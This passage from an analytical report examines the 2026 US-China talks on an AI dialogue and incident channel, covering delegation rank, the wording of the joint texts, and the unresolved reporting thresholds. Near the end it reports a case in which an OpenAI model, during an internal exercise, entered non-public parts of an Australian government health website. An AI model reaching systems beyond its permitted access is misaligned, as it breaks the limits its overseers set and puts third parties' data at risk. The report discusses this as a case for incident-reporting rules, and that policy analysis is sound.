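A director-general led China's delegation in Geneva, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it in New York. He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo but not of its Standing Committee. In late 2023 state media identified him as director of the office of the Party's commission on finance and economics, which Xi heads. Liu He ran that office before him. He Lifeng also took charge of the office of a separate finance commission that the Party created in 2023. Reports on the talks give only his government title, so it is unconfirmed whether he still held both Party posts in September 2026. He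 has no known post in the commissions for foreign affairs, technology, cyberspace or security.

Washington's choice of negotiator partly explains the rise in rank. By July, the United States had picked Treasury Secretary Bessent to handle AI, and Vice Premier He Lifeng was already his counterpart on trade. He Lifeng was therefore the expected choice under protocol, whether or not Beijing thought AI had become more important. This makes the change in the Chinese delegation weaker evidence of Chinese priorities than if Beijing had moved first.

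There are reasons to expect that He Lifeng brought a wider mandate than Yang, and not only a higher title. He worked with Xi in Xiamen in the 1980s and can reach him more easily than a director-general can. He chaired the planning commission from 2017 to 2023, which now coordinates much of China's domestic AI policy. In the trade channel, he can also trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, which Yang could not do.

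The New York talks achieved more on trade than on AI. They helped to produce an arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts worth $30 billion, but the delegation published no result on AI. The leaders then announced two short promises on AI, a further exchange in or by November and an incident channel, for which they gave no date and no definition of an incident. Preparation can explain the difference, because this was the eighth round on trade under this mechanism but the first on AI. The ministries had therefore had many months to agree on trade numbers and get them approved. Rank cannot explain the difference, because the same vice premier led on both subjects.

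He Lifeng also lacks some of the authority an incident channel needs, because a vice premier for the economy does not run the bodies that would collect accident reports. As a Politburo member he could press them, but if they resisted he would need the backing of Xi or the Standing Committee, as Yang would have needed Wang's. The 2019 trade draft had already shown that superiors could strike out what a vice premier had negotiated. On balance, the move gave the negotiators a more direct link to Xi, but there is no good evidence that it let the delegation accept more without asking for approval.

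### The two texts from Washington

Xi and Trump held talks at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, jointly prevent its misuse and keep it under human control. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in Chinese (2026) that Trump agreed that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

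The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry published its own on Saturday, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The State Council's English website used the same wording on AI as the ministry. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes that wording beside the American version.

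| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | The same, for AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | An agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
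| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention |
| Meaning of "incident" | No mention | No mention |
| Who runs the dialogue and the channel | No mention | No mention |

The two governments' sentences about purpose and about the channel match almost word for word. Two press offices working separately would not have produced that, so officials must have agreed on the English text before either side released it. This is the most useful document from the six meetings as evidence that Chinese officials keep to cleared wording, because neither government added a detail of its own to the shared sentences. But that also shows that American officials were just as disciplined, and it doesn't show which side wanted the text to be so short.

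The American text says "by" November, which allowed for a meeting in October, while the Chinese text says "in" November. This difference could be an accident of drafting. The verbs also differ slightly, since the American text treats the dialogue as already existing and the Chinese text says the two sides had agreed to create it. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted New York as the first.

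The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House reported that Xi had agreed to drop it. When reporters asked about this, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American choice. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson added that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", which implies that they did not yet have one. Perhaps Xi politely did not object in conversation, and the Americans recorded that as consent.

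The spokesperson neither contradicted the White House nor accepted a phrase that Chinese policy does not use, which is close to what the rules on mandates would predict. But an official with complete freedom might have given the same answer. China's regulations, its Global AI Governance Initiative and the new World AI Cooperation Organization all use the term "artificial intelligence", and Beijing had no reason to change it for an American president.

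In the Chinese list, the two heads of state "endorse the outcomes" of the trade negotiating teams and give instructions to carry them out. The AI item has no such phrase, does not mention the trade mechanism in which the first session took place, and does not say who should do the work. Chinese officials could cite the agreement on AI to a reluctant colleague, but they had no order in the published text to show. The list also treats AI separately from a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, so the incident channel was apparently not meant as a military hotline, although some commentators compared it to one.

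Despite agreeing on some wording, the two governments wanted different things from the talks. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that such a dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. With positions this far apart, even delegations with wide mandates would probably have produced a text with little substance.

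### What was left for November

The only description of the talks from inside the Chinese delegation comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. In its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side says that time had been very tight and that the two countries therefore planned to take up specific questions in November.

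The article then sets out three subjects that the November round could advance:

- common standards for classifying AI risks, starting with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- the scope, procedure and requirements for reporting incidents;
- a wider setting for the talks, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

A Chinese financial website that reposted the article introduced these as the agenda for November. They are probably the account's own suggestions, because the article quotes the anonymous negotiator only on the shortage of time. No official Chinese source has confirmed them.

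The second subject is effectively the hypothetical 48-hour clause. Yuyuan Tantian argues that a spoken understanding is not enough for the channel, and that the governments would have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A state-linked account would be unlikely to publish this if the leadership had ruled out reporting deadlines, so somebody in Beijing was probably willing to see the idea discussed. That does not mean a delegation has permission to accept it.

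The explanation that there was no time is plausible. The negotiators had one Sunday in New York, most of which went to tariffs, and the summit began that week. However, the leaders had agreed in May to hold these talks, which left four months to prepare a definition of "incident". If Chinese ministries had not produced one by September, it may be because they disagreed, because nobody senior had told them to, or because they doubted that the Americans would bring anything definite. "There was no time" can also be a polite way for a negotiator to say "we had no instructions", so the phrase is consistent with a lack of instructions but is only weak evidence of it.

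The third subject would have been hard for Washington in any event, since it comes close to the global governance that Kratsios had rejected.

American specialists expected modest results. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington on 6 October. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges, such as on how to build test environments that a model cannot escape. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it too early to treat AI as a matter for arms control. Kyle Chan of Brookings said an official dialogue mattered because it carried a "green light from the top in China". Chan's remark supports one part of the claim, that such talks need the leadership's permission to begin, but it does not show how much the leadership has to approve once they are under way.

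### Shenzhen, and a round that may not have happened

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of what Washington wanted. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese government's summary had listed none of the testing work.

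Xi and Trump held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control, much as Xi had said in September.

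Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The agreement would go well beyond Lima, where the leaders had spoken only of nuclear weapons, because it would also cover targeting, drones and many other military uses of software.

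The missing sentence is the clearest case in the series of a difference between what somebody said and what both governments would publish. Xi may have agreed in conversation when nobody had cleared a text with the Chinese armed forces. He could have ordered them to accept one, though hardly overnight. Bessent may also have mistaken a general remark about human control for a specific promise, as an American official may have done with the $200 billion offer in 2018. And the American armed forces might have objected to a written promise as strongly as the Chinese. Whatever the reason, a foreign government should not treat the remark as a Chinese commitment, because there is no published text to which anyone could hold Chinese officials.

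The summit and the November round of the AI Dialogue were separate events, and it is unconfirmed whether that round took place. Some coverage confused the two. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), for instance, summarised Bessent's speech as announcing a new dialogue in Shenzhen, whereas Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would "advance" one. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue. A week later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for November and gave no indication that it had been held.

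Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent was present, and counted that as the promised exchange, or they may have let the month pass without one. Nobody has published the name of a Chinese or American official who staffed such a round. If the round was delayed, the Chinese clearance process is only one possible cause. The American side could also have been slow, since it had needed from May to September to arrange the first session.

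### What the incident channel still lacks

In September both governments agreed to establish the channel, and in November Bessent was still describing it as being set up. No public evidence shows that it has carried a message. According to EconoTimes, neither government has said who would staff it, what would qualify as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

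In China, the Foreign Ministry or He Lifeng's trade team could supply a contact point fairly easily. A threshold would be harder, because every ministry that supervises AI would have to consent to it. In the United States, agencies and companies would also have to agree on what to disclose, and Trump's reluctance about guardrails would probably make that harder.

To get around some of this, Chan, at Brookings, suggested that the two sides begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, including some that is already public, and put off the detailed rules. A Chinese delegation could probably do that within a narrow mandate, since it would disclose little that its superiors had not already released. But the channel would then be least useful for incidents that outsiders have not heard of.

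A case from June 2026 shows why the threshold for notifying the other government matters. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington could reasonably have said nothing to Beijing under the American proposal in New York, which covered threats to national security, but China could reasonably have expected a call under the published text, which covers AI incidents without qualification. If a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, the official responsible for the channel in Beijing would have had no agreed text specifying whether to call, and would almost certainly have asked for permission first.
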